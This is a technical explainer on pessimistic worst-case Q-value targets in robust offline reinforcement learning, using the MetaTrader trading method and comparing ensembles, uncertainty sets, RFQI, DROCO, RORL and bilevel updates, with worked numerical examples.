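| 1 | 0 | 50th | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 33rd | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 20th | 0.70 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 11th | 0.61 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1st | 0.43 |

The last column shows that the minimum varies less from one set of draws to another as the number of candidates $N$ grows. But the value it varies around also falls. With the strict minimum, increasing $N$ therefore always makes the estimate both more precise and more pessimistic. Guo and colleagues prove, without assuming normal distributions, that the final Q-values in their method also fall as $N$ grows for a fixed $k$.

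Correlation between the targets reduces the effect. If every pair of targets has correlation $\rho$, their shared variation moves the mean and the minimum together, so the gap between them is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times what it would be for independent targets. With a correlation of 0.9, the minimum of four targets is 0.33 standard deviations below the mean, and the minimum of 100 is 0.79 below, which is still less than for four independent targets. MetaTrader's four targets share the same order, account and networks, so their correlation is probably high. Separately trained Q-networks can have the same problem. An and colleagues needed 500 of them on one hopping-robot dataset and attributed this to the networks being too similar.

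The calculation also assumes that all the targets have the same average, but the averages may differ across altered markets. If the policy tends to hold the stocks that rise most, the inverted day will usually give the lowest target. Adding a dozen milder transformations would then change almost nothing, while adding a single harsher one could lower nearly every target. In practice, the severity of the worst transformation may matter more than the number of transformations.

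### How a small shortfall accumulates

Bootstrapping makes the pessimism much larger than a single target suggests, in the same way that it adds up the residual errors in Fujimoto and colleagues' analysis. If the worst-case rule lowers every target by the same amount $c$, the final values are too low by the discounted sum of these shortfalls:

$$c+\gamma c+\gamma^2c+\cdots=\frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first $c$ comes from the current target, the second from the next day's target, and so on. The final values are $10c$ too low at a discount factor of 0.9 and $100c$ too low at 0.99. In the four-target example, the minimum was 0.11 below the ordinary target. If the same gap recurred at every step, a true value of 1.00 would be estimated as −0.10 at a discount factor of 0.9.

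For a more realistic case, suppose a stock's daily return averages 0.1% with a standard deviation of 1%, and the altered days give independent returns from the same distribution. The values then fall by the following amounts:

| Number of targets | Shortfall per target | Final shortfall, $\gamma=0.9$ | Final shortfall, $\gamma=0.95$ | Final shortfall, $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0103 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 1.03 |
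| 8 | 0.0142 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 0.0251 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.51 |

At $\gamma=0.99$, the true value of holding the stock is $0.001/0.01=0.10$. With four targets, the critic would learn a value of −0.93.

The worst-case target lowers the value by 1.03, far more than taking the worst of four complete futures would. The discounted sum of the daily returns has a standard deviation of $0.01/\sqrt{1-0.99^2}\approx0.071$, so the lowest of four complete futures would on average be only 0.073 below the mean. The worst-case target is so much lower because it uses a bad version of every day. It can combine an inverted day, then a reversed one, then another inverted one, although no single altered history contains that sequence.

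Repeated updates for a fixed policy converge to one set of Q-values, as Guo and colleagues prove for their version. If two sets of Q-values differ by at most $\epsilon$, the targets calculated from them differ by at most $\gamma\epsilon$, and taking a minimum cannot increase that difference. This argument assumes that the values are calculated exactly, so it does not guarantee convergence for a neural network trained on samples.

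MetaTrader's second training stage should undo some of the accumulated pessimism. The critic trains on ordinary targets, which add no further underestimation, so each full round of updates multiplies the existing underestimation by the discount factor $\gamma$. Halving it takes about seven rounds at $\gamma=0.9$ and 69 at $\gamma=0.99$. Yuan and colleagues train for 30,000 steps in the first stage and 5,000 in the second, but their list of training settings omits $\gamma$, so it is unclear how much underestimation remains.

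Some of this lowering may also be useful, because it counteracts overestimation. In the earlier example of an endless line of states, overestimation added 1.35 to each target and pushed the values from 10 towards 23.5. Lowering each target by 1.35 would cancel this exactly, but lowering it by 2 would bring the values down to 3.5. Yuan and colleagues compared their critic's predictions with the discounted rewards received along the same trajectories in Chinese stock data. The critic tended to overestimate with the ordinary target, and its predictions were considerably closer to the true values with the worst-case target. The overestimation and the lowering may have roughly cancelled, which might not happen with a different $N$ or discount factor.

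### When the shortfall changes the decision

The worst-case target affects the trader's decisions only when it lowers the value of some orders more than others. A constant shortfall would lower the value of every order equally, so the trader would still make the same choices.

In the earlier example, the trader who buys 50 shares earns 5% on the recorded next day and loses 5% on the inverted one. Buying 100 shares earns or loses 10%, and buying none gives zero on either day. If the value of everything afterwards is the same in every case, the ordinary target favours buying 100 shares, and the lower of the two targets favours buying none. The returns on the two days average zero for each order, so the mean of the two targets ranks all three orders equally.

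Taking the minimum thus penalizes exposure to the altered markets. With four independent daily returns like those in the table above, the worst return on a stock would average −0.93%, compared with zero for cash. A trader who followed the rule strictly would hardly ever buy anything. But MetaTrader buys stocks and makes money in its tests, so something must limit the penalty. The second training stage and the correlation between the four targets are both likely reasons.

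### Choosing between the mean, a low quantile and the minimum

The choice of rule depends partly on how much the designer trusts the altered data. Suppose the reversed day in the four-target example contained an impossible price jump that lowered its target from 0.81 to 0.41.

| Rule | Original four targets | With the faulty reversed day |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Second lowest | 0.835 | 0.835 |
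| Lowest | 0.81 | 0.41 |

The minimum passes on the whole error, the mean passes on a quarter of it, and the second-lowest target does not change.

Averaging makes sense when the copies are different views of the same situation, as in Sinha and colleagues' method, which adds tiny amounts of noise to a robot's state. DrQ, a method for learning from images, averages targets over several altered versions of an image to reduce the variance of the value estimates, according to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The differences between such copies are mostly noise, which averaging reduces. If the errors are independent, the mean of four copies has half the standard deviation of a single copy, and the mean of 100 has a tenth. But a rising market and a falling one are different situations, and averaging their targets hides the possibility of a loss.

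A low quantile, such as the second lowest of ten, keeps some protection without depending on a single candidate. It also allows precision and pessimism to be adjusted separately. Guo and colleagues show that taking the $k$th lowest of $N$ values is equivalent to weighting some models more than others, with the greatest weight on the model at the $(k-1)/(N-1)$ quantile of next values. For the second lowest of ten, that is the 11th percentile. The 12th lowest of 100 has its greatest weight at the same percentile but concentrates more closely around it. The lowest of 100 would put the greatest weight on the worst model.

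The experiments with ten candidates compare the minimum with two less pessimistic choices. The scores, measured in the real simulator, are averages over four training runs on data from a moderately skilled policy.

| Value used in the target | Hopping robot | Walking robot | Running robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 106.2 | 82.6 | 70.7 |
| Second lowest | 106.8 | 94.2 | 75.6 |
| Third lowest | 90.8 | 105.1 | 77.3 |

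Taking the lowest value was not best for any of the three robots. Less pessimism was clearly better for the walking robot, but taking the third-lowest value made the hopping robot's results worse and much less consistent, with a standard deviation of 17.5 between runs. With the second-lowest value, reducing the number of candidates $N$ from 10 to 5 also raised the walking robot's score, to 112.7, but lowered the hopping robot's to 90.2. The best degree of pessimism therefore varies between tasks, even when the method and the type of data are the same.

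For the walking robot, taking the minimum also made the predicted score far too low. When the lowest of ten values determined each step, the trained policy scored 33.3 in the pessimistic simulation and 82.6 in the real one. With the third lowest, the scores were 82.5 and 105.1.

MetaTrader has only four candidate targets, so a quantile offers few choices. If the targets are independent and normally distributed, the lowest is on average 1.03 standard deviations below the mean, and the second lowest is 0.30 below. Subtracting an adjustable multiple of the standard deviation from the mean would allow estimates in between. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this with several Q-networks, and points out that taking the minimum is roughly the same calculation with a fixed multiple.

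Yuan and colleagues did not test whether the lowest of the four transformed targets works better than their mean or the second lowest. The "minimum" and "mean" methods in their comparison combine five Q-networks on recorded data. The second lowest would be a natural alternative to try first, because substituted next states can create unrealistic price jumps, and one faulty copy could not lower the second lowest target below the lowest of the other three.

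## Worst-case values from uncertainty sets, ensembles and adversarial perturbations

MetaTrader takes its worst case over four versions of the next trading day. Other robust methods take it over models of the environment, over value functions that fit the data, or over small errors in the observed state. Several of these methods have proven guarantees, but only under particular assumptions about the data and the environment.

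### The robust Bellman equation

Nobody can compare every policy in every environment of an uncertainty set, but the robust Bellman equation reduces the search for the best worst case to one step at a time:

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P\in\,\mathcal U(s,a)}\mathbb E_{s'\sim P}\Big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\Big].$$

The equation holds when the set is rectangular, meaning that the worst transition probabilities for one state and action do not restrict those for any other. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* that such sets can be too conservative, because they allow the worst case to occur for every state and action at once. MetaTrader's target has the same weakness, since it can combine a bad version of every day.

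The robust equation averages over next states before it takes the minimum over plausible models, so randomness in the next state does not by itself lower the value. If the only plausible model leads to next values of 0.81 and 0.955 with equal chance, the robust equation uses their average, 0.8825, while MetaTrader's rule would use the lower value, 0.81.

### A soft minimum from the KL divergence

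One common uncertainty set contains every distribution $P$ that is close to an estimated distribution $P^0$ in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathbb E_P[\log(P/P^0)]\le\delta$. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as $P$ moves probability between outcomes. The set contains infinitely many distributions, but a dual formula replaces the search through them with a search for a single number $L$. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, state it as

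$$\min_{\mathrm{KL}(P\|P^0)\le\delta}\mathbb E_P[V]=\max_{L\ge0}\Big\{-L\log\mathbb E_{P^0}\big[e^{-V/L}\big]-L\delta\Big\}.$$

Only the estimated distribution appears on the right-hand side. The first term is a soft minimum, which for equally likely values is $-L\log\operatorname{mean}\exp(-x/L)$. For the four targets in the earlier example, 0.92, 0.835, 0.81 and 0.955, it is about 0.851 at $L=0.05$, between the minimum of 0.81 and the mean of 0.88. It moves toward the minimum as $L$ decreases (0.823 at $L=0.01$) and toward the mean as $L$ increases (0.878 at $L=1$).

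The soft minimum corresponds to reweighting the four days in proportion to $e^{-x/L}$. At $L=0.05$, the reversed day gets 56% of the weight, the inverted day 34%, the recorded day 6% and the downsampled day 3%. The average target under these weights is 0.830, and their KL divergence from equal weights is 0.415. The soft minimum is this average plus $L$ times the divergence, or $0.830+0.05\times0.415=0.851$. If the designer sets $\delta=0.415$, the formula gives $L=0.05$ and subtracts $0.05\times0.415$ from the soft minimum, so the worst case is 0.830.

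MetaTrader's minimum is the extreme case. Moving all the probability onto one of four equally likely days requires a divergence of $\log4\approx1.39$, so when $\delta$ is at least that large, the worst case is the lowest target.

Softening the minimum gives little protection against a faulty candidate. Including the faulty reversed day from the earlier example, whose target is 0.41, would lower the soft minimum at $L=0.05$ from 0.851 to 0.479.

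Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) also note in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* that the distributions in a KL set cover only next states that the estimated environment can already produce. A set built around a calm market can make the market's worst days more frequent, but it cannot add a crash. Transformed data can add one, and the two methods can be combined. For example, a designer could give the recorded day a probability of 70% and each altered day 10%. The soft minimum at $L=0.05$ would then be 0.881, compared with 0.92 for the recorded day alone. The plain minimum cannot take these probabilities into account.

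### Why samples bias the soft minimum

The true distribution of next states is unknown in practice, so the expectation in the formula can be replaced with an average over $n$ samples, but this gives a value that is too high on average. The sample average of $e^{-V/L}$ is unbiased, but the formula takes its negative logarithm, which is convex. By Jensen's inequality, the expected result is therefore at least the true value.

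For the four equally likely targets, the estimate from one sample averages 0.880, the ordinary mean, because the soft minimum of a single value is the value itself. With two independent samples it averages 0.865, and with ten about 0.853, compared with a true value of 0.851. For large $n$ the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

This is a serious problem offline, because a dataset of continuous states rarely contains the same state and action twice. When each pair has only one recorded next state, the formula returns the ordinary target, so the value estimate is no more conservative than usual.

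Multilevel Monte Carlo, which some robust Q-learning methods use, removes the bias without needing infinitely many samples. Let $F_n$ be the soft minimum calculated from $n$ samples. The value that the method needs is the average of $F_1$ plus the average changes from one sample to two, from two to four, from four to eight and so on:

$$F_\infty=\mathbb E[F_1]+\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\big(\mathbb E[F_{2^{k+1}}]-\mathbb E[F_{2^k}]\big).$$

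The method estimates this infinite sum by choosing one of its terms at random:

1. Draw one next state and calculate $F_1$.
2. Choose a level $K$ with probability $p_K$, and draw $2^{K+1}$ more next states.
3. Calculate the soft minimum of all the new values, and subtract the average of the soft minima of their two halves.
4. Divide this correction by $p_K$ and add it to $F_1$.

Dividing by $p_K$ corrects for how rarely the method chooses each level, so the estimate is unbiased. If the probability is multiplied by a factor between $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac12$ from one level to the next, both the expected number of samples and the variance are finite.

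A single estimate can still be far off. Suppose the first draw is 0.835 and the method chooses level 0, which has probability $\tfrac58$. If the next two draws are 0.92 and 0.81, their soft minimum is 0.839 and their average is 0.865, so the correction is $-0.026/0.625=-0.041$. Adding this to the first draw gives an estimate of 0.794, which is lower than any of the four targets.

A simulator can sample several next states for the same state and action, but a fixed dataset usually can't provide them. MetaTrader could use a soft minimum over its four days without the correction, because it can calculate all four targets.

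With enough samples, the uncorrected formula is also accurate. Wang and colleagues assume a simulator that supplies $N$ next states for every state and action, and they prove how many are enough to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best worst case. The best earlier bound on the total number of samples grew as

$$\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{p_\wedge(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2},$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $p_\wedge$ is the smallest positive transition probability. For very small uncertainty sets, their new bound drops $p_\wedge$ and one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which makes robust learning no more expensive than ordinary learning. For $\delta\ge\log(1/p_\wedge)$, the number is about $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|/p_\wedge$ whatever the accuracy, because the learner only has to find out which next states are possible. If one possible transition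 has a probability of 0.001, that still takes thousands of samples for each state and action.

### Robust fitted Q-iteration

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022) introduced robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), which works with one next state per record. Its uncertainty set is based on total variation distance and allows up to a share $\rho$ of the probability to move from some next states to any others, including states that never followed in the data.

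They also assume a fail state, which gives no reward and has no exit, such as a robot that has fallen and cannot get up. The worst environment takes the $\rho$ most valuable share of next states and replaces it with the fail state. Writing $V(s')$ for the highest Q-value in the next state, the worst-case next value is

$$\max_{\eta}\big\{(1-\rho)\,\eta-\mathbb E_{P^0}[\max(\eta-V(s'),0)]\big\}.$$

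If the next values 0.92, 0.835, 0.81 and 0.955 are equally likely and $\rho=0.25$, the environment replaces 0.955 with zero and the average falls from 0.88 to 0.64. The formula gives the same answer at $\eta=0.92$.

Solving for $\eta$ separately at every state and action would require many next states for each. RFQI instead trains a second network $g(s,a)$ to predict the best $\eta$, using the whole dataset, so similar states and actions share information. The critic's target can then be written as

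$$y=r+\gamma\big[\min\{V(s'),\,g(s,a)\}-\rho\,g(s,a)\big].$$

The network $g$ caps the value of lucky outcomes, and the last term penalizes the chance of failure. Once $g$ is fixed, the target does not apply a logarithm or any other nonlinear function to an average over next states, so a single recorded next state gives an unbiased estimate of the target.

Panaganti and colleagues prove that the gap between the learned policy's worst-case return and the best possible one shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ with the number of records $N$, apart from the networks' approximation error and a term that vanishes with more iterations. The multiplier on $1/\sqrt N$ includes $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is a million at $\gamma=0.99$. The proof also assumes that the data adequately cover every state and action that any policy would visit in the training environment. This rules out the problem of unrecorded actions,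 so the guarantee covers a changed environment but not sparse data.

The fail state makes the method very cautious. When all next values are equal, the worst case multiplies them by $1-\rho$, which has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from $\gamma$ to $\gamma(1-\rho)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.1$, a reward of 1 at every step has a value of about 9 instead of 100. A fail state with a value of zero is the worst outcome only if values are never negative. Trading returns can be negative, so the designer would have to shift the reward scale to meet this condition.

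In tests with 20 runs each, Panaganti and his coauthors changed the force applied in a pole-balancing task and the joint stiffness of a hopping robot. RFQI lost less reward than its non-robust counterparts as the changes grew. On the pole task, it did about as well as a robust online method trained on data from several versions of the environment, although RFQI's data came from only one.

### The worst of several learned models

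Lin and colleagues build the uncertainty set from the data. They train an ensemble of neural networks to predict the next state and reward, and for each update they use the network that gives the lowest target. Their method, robust regularized policy iteration (RRPI), calculates

$$y=r+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P}\mathbb E_{s'\sim p}\Big[\alpha\log\mathbb E_{a'\sim\mu}\,e^{Q(s',a')/\alpha}\Big],$$

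where $\mathcal P$ is the ensemble and $\mu$ is the previous policy. The expression in brackets is a soft maximum over actions, the mirror image of the KL soft minimum over next states. It comes from a penalty on the KL divergence between the new policy and the previous one, and a larger $\alpha$ keeps the two closer together.

The penalty allows a short proof that no round of updates lowers the worst-case return. Keeping the current policy incurs no penalty, so the best new policy's penalised worst-case return must be at least as high as the current worst-case return. Removing the penalty can only raise it. Lin and colleagues also prove that the policies converge to the best one for the ensemble. Both results assume that each round finds the exact optimum, which neural networks only approximate, and they apply to the real environment only if it resembles a member of the ensemble.

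On 18 locomotion datasets, RRPI averaged 89.1, Guo and colleagues' method, which uses the second lowest of ten sampled models, averaged 88.2, and CQL averaged 73.7. RRPI beat Guo and colleagues' method on 11 of the 18. These results do not show that using the minimum is better than using the second lowest, because the two methods also update their policies differently. In Guo and colleagues' own comparison, which changed only the rank, the second lowest did better.

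A more informative test replaced the worst model with a randomly chosen one, which amounts to a noisy average over the ensemble. Scores fell on all 18 datasets, typically by about 10%, and varied more between runs. The largest drop, 72%, was for the hopping robot on data from random actions, where models have little to learn from and their predictions are most likely to differ.

Every model learns from the same data, so the ensemble offers little protection against a changed environment. With ample data the models agree, and the minimum is close to the ordinary target even if the environment has changed since the data were collected. All 18 scores come from the same simulated robots that produced the data.

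### Moving each next state a short distance

Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested their method, DROCO, on changed robots in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*. DROCO combines a small dataset from the intended environment with a larger one from a related environment, such as an imperfect simulator. It uses worst-case values only for the related data.

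The uncertainty set uses the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Qiao and colleagues replace the search over environments with a search around each recorded next state:

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal U}\mathbb E_{s'\sim P}[V(s')]\quad\longrightarrow\quad\mathbb E_{s'\sim P^0}\Big[\min_{\bar s:\,d(s',\bar s)\le\epsilon}V(\bar s)\Big].$$

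This resembles MetaTrader's substitution of altered next days, except that a distance limit replaces the designer's list. The two sides are equal only if the limit $\epsilon$ applies to every next state, though Qiao and colleagues present them as equal without that condition. Their definition limits the average distance, so an environment could leave half of the next states unchanged and move the rest by $2\epsilon$, perhaps over a cliff that the search on the right-hand side would never reach.

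Their guarantee assumes that the region around each related next state contains every next state the intended environment could produce, and that Q-values change by at most $K$ per unit of distance between states. Under these assumptions, the learned values are never too high and are too low by at most $2\gamma\epsilon K/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is $198\,\epsilon K$, which allows a large underestimate even when the region is small.

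In practice, DROCO takes the lowest value over the predictions of an ensemble of models trained on data from the intended environment. The guarantee for this version is weak. With five models and a prediction error of 0.05, the bound allows an overestimate of up to 41% of the largest possible value. The bound also gets looser as models are added, even though another model can only lower the minimum, so the actual overestimate is probably much smaller.

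DROCO also lets the designer choose how far to lower the next state's value toward the lowest prediction. Its target is $r+\gamma[V(s')-\beta u]$, where $u$ is the gap between the recorded next state's value and the lowest predicted one, so $\beta=1$ gives the minimum and $\beta=0.5$ goes halfway. Values of $\beta$ up to 1 worked for most tasks, which Qiao and colleagues take as a sign that the minimum is often too low. On one set of medium-quality data, a hopping robot did best with $\beta=0.1$ and a walking robot with $\beta=1.0$. Guo and colleagues saw the reverse pattern, so how much to lower the value depends on the method and data as well as the robot.

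DROCO scored a total of 1,105 across 16 tasks whose related data came from robots with restricted joints, while the next best method scored 970. Qiao and colleagues then tested the trained policies on an altered version of the running robot. The comparison methods, IGDF and OTDF, also learn from two environments but have no protection against later changes.

| Change to the running robot | DROCO's loss | OTDF's loss | IGDF's loss |
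|---|---|---|---|
| Mild restriction of the joints | 19% | over 50% | over 50% |
| Mild change of body shape | 42% | 62% | 79% |
| Strongest adversarial change to the next state | 38% | 74% | 84% |

OTDF scored higher than DROCO on the unaltered robot, 79.6 against 67.4, but DROCO scored higher under the mild joint restriction. DROCO's score fell more when the body shape changed than when the joints were restricted. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to the related data, which contained restricted joints but no altered bodies.

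### Ensembles of value functions

A simpler approach keeps the recorded next state unchanged and takes the worst case over several critics. An and colleagues use SAC's target but take the minimum over $N$ critics, $\min_{k=1,\dots,N}$, instead of two, $\min_{k=1,2}$.

The networks start from different random weights. After training, they tend to agree on actions recorded in the data and disagree on others, so taking the minimum of their estimates lowers the values of unfamiliar actions most. The method fails if the networks are so similar that they all overestimate the value of the same action.

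An and colleagues' improved version, EDAC, discourages this. For each pair of networks, it calculates how a small change in the action would change each network's value (the gradient) and penalises the pair if the two gradients point the same way. At least one network is then likely to give a lower value when the policy moves away from the recorded actions.

EDAC can score much higher than a plain ensemble of the same size. In *RORL*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022) ran both with ten networks. On medium-quality data for the hopping robot, the plain ensemble scored 0.8 and EDAC scored 103.6. Over 15 datasets, the plain ensemble totaled 762 and EDAC totaled 1,069. EDAC's published total, with up to 50 networks on some tasks, was 1,243.

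Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that taking the minimum across networks separately for each action can also produce a combination of errors that no single network makes. Suppose one network values two actions at 10 and 6, another values them at 6 and 10, and the policy chooses each action half the time. Both networks value the policy at 8, but taking the minimum for each action gives 6.

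Their method, ERSAC, replaces the separate minima with a set $\mathcal U(s')$ of plausible value vectors, each listing a value for every action:

$$y=r+\gamma\min_{q\in\,\mathcal U(s')}\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[q(a')-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')\big].$$

If the set is a box, with a separate range for each action, the method reduces to the ensemble minimum. If it is the convex hull of the networks' vectors, which contains only their weighted averages, the worst case in the example above is 8. If it is an ellipsoid fitted to the vectors, the worst case is the policy's average value across the networks minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The designer sets this multiple by choosing the ellipsoid's size.

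The shape of the uncertainty set mattered most when data were scarce. The scores below are scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and a reference policy gets 100. RiverSwim is a small task in which an agent swims against a current, and LunarLander is a simulated spacecraft landing.

| Task and data | Box | Convex hull | Ellipsoid covering 90% of the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 10 records per state | 47 | 58 | 60 |
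| RiverSwim, 1,000 records per state | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 records | 69 | 74 | 97 |
| LunarLander, 100,000 records | 98 | 100 | 104 |

On the smallest RiverSwim dataset, an ellipsoid large enough to cover every network scored 55, so leaving out the most extreme estimates helped, much as the second-lowest target does. Chenreddy and Delage tested only tasks with finitely many actions and have not yet proved how close their method comes to the best policy for a given amount of data.

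### Zhou's bi-level method

Ensembles apply pessimism at every step, and bootstrapping then adds up the shortfalls. Zhou (2023), in *Bi-Level Offline Policy Optimization with Limited Exploration*, applies it once to a whole value function. The lower level collects every value function that fits the data and chooses the one that gives the policy the lowest value in the starting state $s_0$. The upper level chooses the policy whose lowest value is highest:

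$$\max_\pi\ \min_{q\in\mathcal Q_\varepsilon(\pi)}q(s_0,\pi).$$

This is a different use of "bi-level" from MetaTrader's, where the nested problem is a trial gradient step.

A function $q$ belongs to the confidence set $\mathcal Q_\varepsilon(\pi)$ if its average error in the Bellman equation is small under many different weightings $w$ of the data:

$$\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(s_i,a_i)\big(r_i+\gamma q(s_i',\pi)-q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every allowed }w.$$

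The different weightings stop a positive error in one part of the data from cancelling a negative error in another. The method averages the errors without squaring them because squaring would bring back the sampling problem of the KL formula. For example, if there is no reward or discounting and the next value is 0 or 2 with equal chance, the correct current value is 1 and the errors are $-1$ and $+1$. The errors average zero, but their squares average 1, so squaring would make a correct function look wrong.

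Zhou's main guarantee requires the class of candidate functions to contain the true value function of every policy under consideration. It does not require the data to cover all actions, or even those of the best policy. Instead, the bound includes a term for extrapolation to states and actions missing from the data, which can be large. The learned policy's shortfall against any policy that the data do cover shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

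The exact method requires too much computation to run. The practical version replaces the confidence set with a penalty, and its bound shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data instead of four times as much. In two simulated tasks with 1,500 records each, the practical version did better than most of the established offline methods in almost every setting.

### Errors in the observed state

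A faulty sensor can mislead a policy even when the environment has not changed. RORL, the method of Yang and colleagues, addresses this by using a small ball of states $\hat s$ around each recorded state $s$, in which no coordinate differs from that of $s$ by more than $\epsilon$. The critic's ordinary target is the minimum over ten networks, and extra terms in the training loss account for the worst case over states in the ball.

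One term trains the critic to reduce the change in the recorded action's value at the perturbed state $\hat s$ where that change is largest. With $\Delta=Q(\hat s,a)-Q(s,a)$, the penalty is $(1-\tau)\Delta^2$ when $\Delta$ is positive and $\tau\Delta^2$ when it is negative, with $\tau$ at most 0.5. At $\tau=0.2$, the penalty is 0.8 for an increase of 1 and 0.2 for a decrease of 1, which lets the critic give unfamiliar states low values more easily than high ones. Another term lowers the value of the policy's own actions in perturbed states by the standard deviation across the ten networks. A similar smoothing term for the policy penalizes the largest change in its choice of action under perturbation.

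Yang and colleagues prove a tighter bound on the policy's shortfall than the bound for Pessimistic Bootstrapping, an earlier ensemble method. The proof assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in known features and that the agent observes the state correctly, so it does not cover sensor errors. In experiments where an attacker altered the observations of three simulated robots, RORL lost less of its score than the plain ensemble and EDAC did. On the walking robot, removing the penalty on unfamiliar actions in perturbed states hurt performance most, and removing the critic's smoothing term hurt it least.

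When trained with very small perturbations, RORL also scored 1,286 over the 15 datasets without any attack, slightly above EDAC's 1,243. So a little smoothing need not reduce performance under normal conditions. But smoothing does not prepare the policy for a changed environment, because the recorded next states stay the same.

### How much caution remains with unlimited data

The methods differ most when data are plentiful but out of date. The table shows how much pessimism each would keep if it had unlimited data from the old environment.

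| Method | Worst case over | Pessimism left |
|---|---|---|
| RFQI | Transition distributions within a fixed distance | All of it |
| RRPI | Learned environment models | Little, because the models agree |
| DROCO | Next states within a distance, or predictions of them | All with a fixed distance, little with predictions |
| Q-ensembles and ERSAC | Estimates of the same Q-values | Little for recorded actions |
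| Zhou's method | Value functions that fit the data | Little for policies that the data cover |
| RORL | Small errors in the observed state | The smoothing terms remain |
| MetaTrader | Recorded and altered next days | All of it |

MetaTrader is therefore closer to RFQI than to the ensembles, and its minimum can also be written as a robust Bellman equation. The uncertainty set contains every probability distribution over the four next days, and the worst distribution puts all its probability on the day with the lowest target. If the critic were exact and every future day matched one of the four, the policy would earn at least its predicted value.

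This guarantee's weakness is that a real day will never match any of the four exactly. RFQI's proof covers every environment within a stated distance, so a user can ask whether a particular change falls within that distance. Yuan and colleagues give no such distance for their transformations.

A margin for the mismatch could make the guarantee more realistic. If every real next state were within distance $d$ of one of the four, and the value changed by at most $K$ per unit of distance, the predicted value could be too high by up to $\gamma Kd/(1-\gamma)$, ignoring reward errors. With $K=1$, $d=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the margin is 0.99, about ten times the true value of holding the stock in the earlier example.

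## The bilevel update: a trial step on one batch, judged on another

Besides the worst-case target, which changes the value that the critic learns, MetaTrader uses a bilevel update, which changes how the critic and the actor learn from each batch. Ordinary training takes every step that lowers the loss on the current batch, even if the step only fits quirks of that batch. A bilevel update takes a trial step on one batch, tests the result on another, and then changes the real parameters so that the same kind of step would do better on the second batch.

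### The outer gradient

Let $w$ be the model's parameters, $L_{\text{train}}$ the loss on the first batch and $L_{\text{held}}$ the loss on the held-out batch. The inner step gives the temporary parameters

$$w'=w-a\,\nabla L_{\text{train}}(w),$$

where $a$ is the inner learning rate. The outer step changes $w$ to lower $L_{\text{held}}(w')$ and then discards $w'$. A change in $w$ affects $w'$ in two ways, because it moves the starting point and also alters the gradient that determines the trial step. By the chain rule, the outer gradient is

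$$\nabla_w L_{\text{held}}(w')=\big(I-a\,H_{\text{train}}(w)\big)\,\nabla L_{\text{held}}(w').$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_{\text{train}}$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how the training gradient changes with $w$. For a network with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries, but the update needs only its product with one vector, which an extra backward pass can compute.

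For a small inner step, a first-order expansion shows what the method favours:

$$L_{\text{held}}(w')\approx L_{\text{held}}(w)-a\,\nabla L_{\text{train}}(w)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{held}}(w).$$

The last term contains the inner product of the two gradients, which measures their alignment. A step that lowers the loss on the training batch also lowers the loss on the held-out batch if this product is positive, and raises it if the product is negative. Lowering $L_{\text{held}}(w')$ therefore favors parameters with a lower held-out loss and better-aligned gradients.

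### A worked example with one parameter

Suppose $w=0$, $a=0.1$ and the training loss is $(w-1)^2/2$. The training gradient is $-1$, so the trial step moves the parameter to $w'=0.1$. The table compares two possible held-out losses.

| Held-out loss | Value at $w=0$ | Value at $w'=0.1$ | Value from the expansion | Full outer gradient | Gradient without the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(w-2)^2/2$ | 2 | 1.805 | 1.8 | −1.71 | −1.9 |
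| $(w+1)^2/2$ | 0.5 | 0.605 | 0.6 | 0.99 | 1.1 |

The first held-out loss has its minimum at 2, on the same side as the training minimum, so the trial step lowers this loss. The outer gradient is negative, and the outer step increases $w$. The second held-out loss has its minimum at $-1$, so the trial step raises it, and the outer step decreases $w$, moving it in the opposite direction from the trial step.

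The last column shows the first-order approximation, which drops the Hessian factor and uses $\nabla L_{\text{held}}(w')$ alone. In the first row the full gradient is $(1-0.1)\times(-1.9)=-1.71$, so the approximation is about 11% too large in magnitude. The approximation keeps part of the alignment effect because it uses the held-out gradient after the trial step. The held-out gradient at $w=0$ is $-2$. Moving to $w'$ raises it by 0.1, and the Hessian factor raises it by another 0.19.

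The gradient of the inner product has two parts, $H_{\text{held}}\nabla L_{\text{train}}$ and $H_{\text{train}}\nabla L_{\text{held}}$, and the first-order approximation keeps only the first. If the two batches swap roles equally often, the approximation keeps half of the alignment effect on average. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018) derives similar terms for batches from a single task and finds that they increase the inner product between the batches' gradients.

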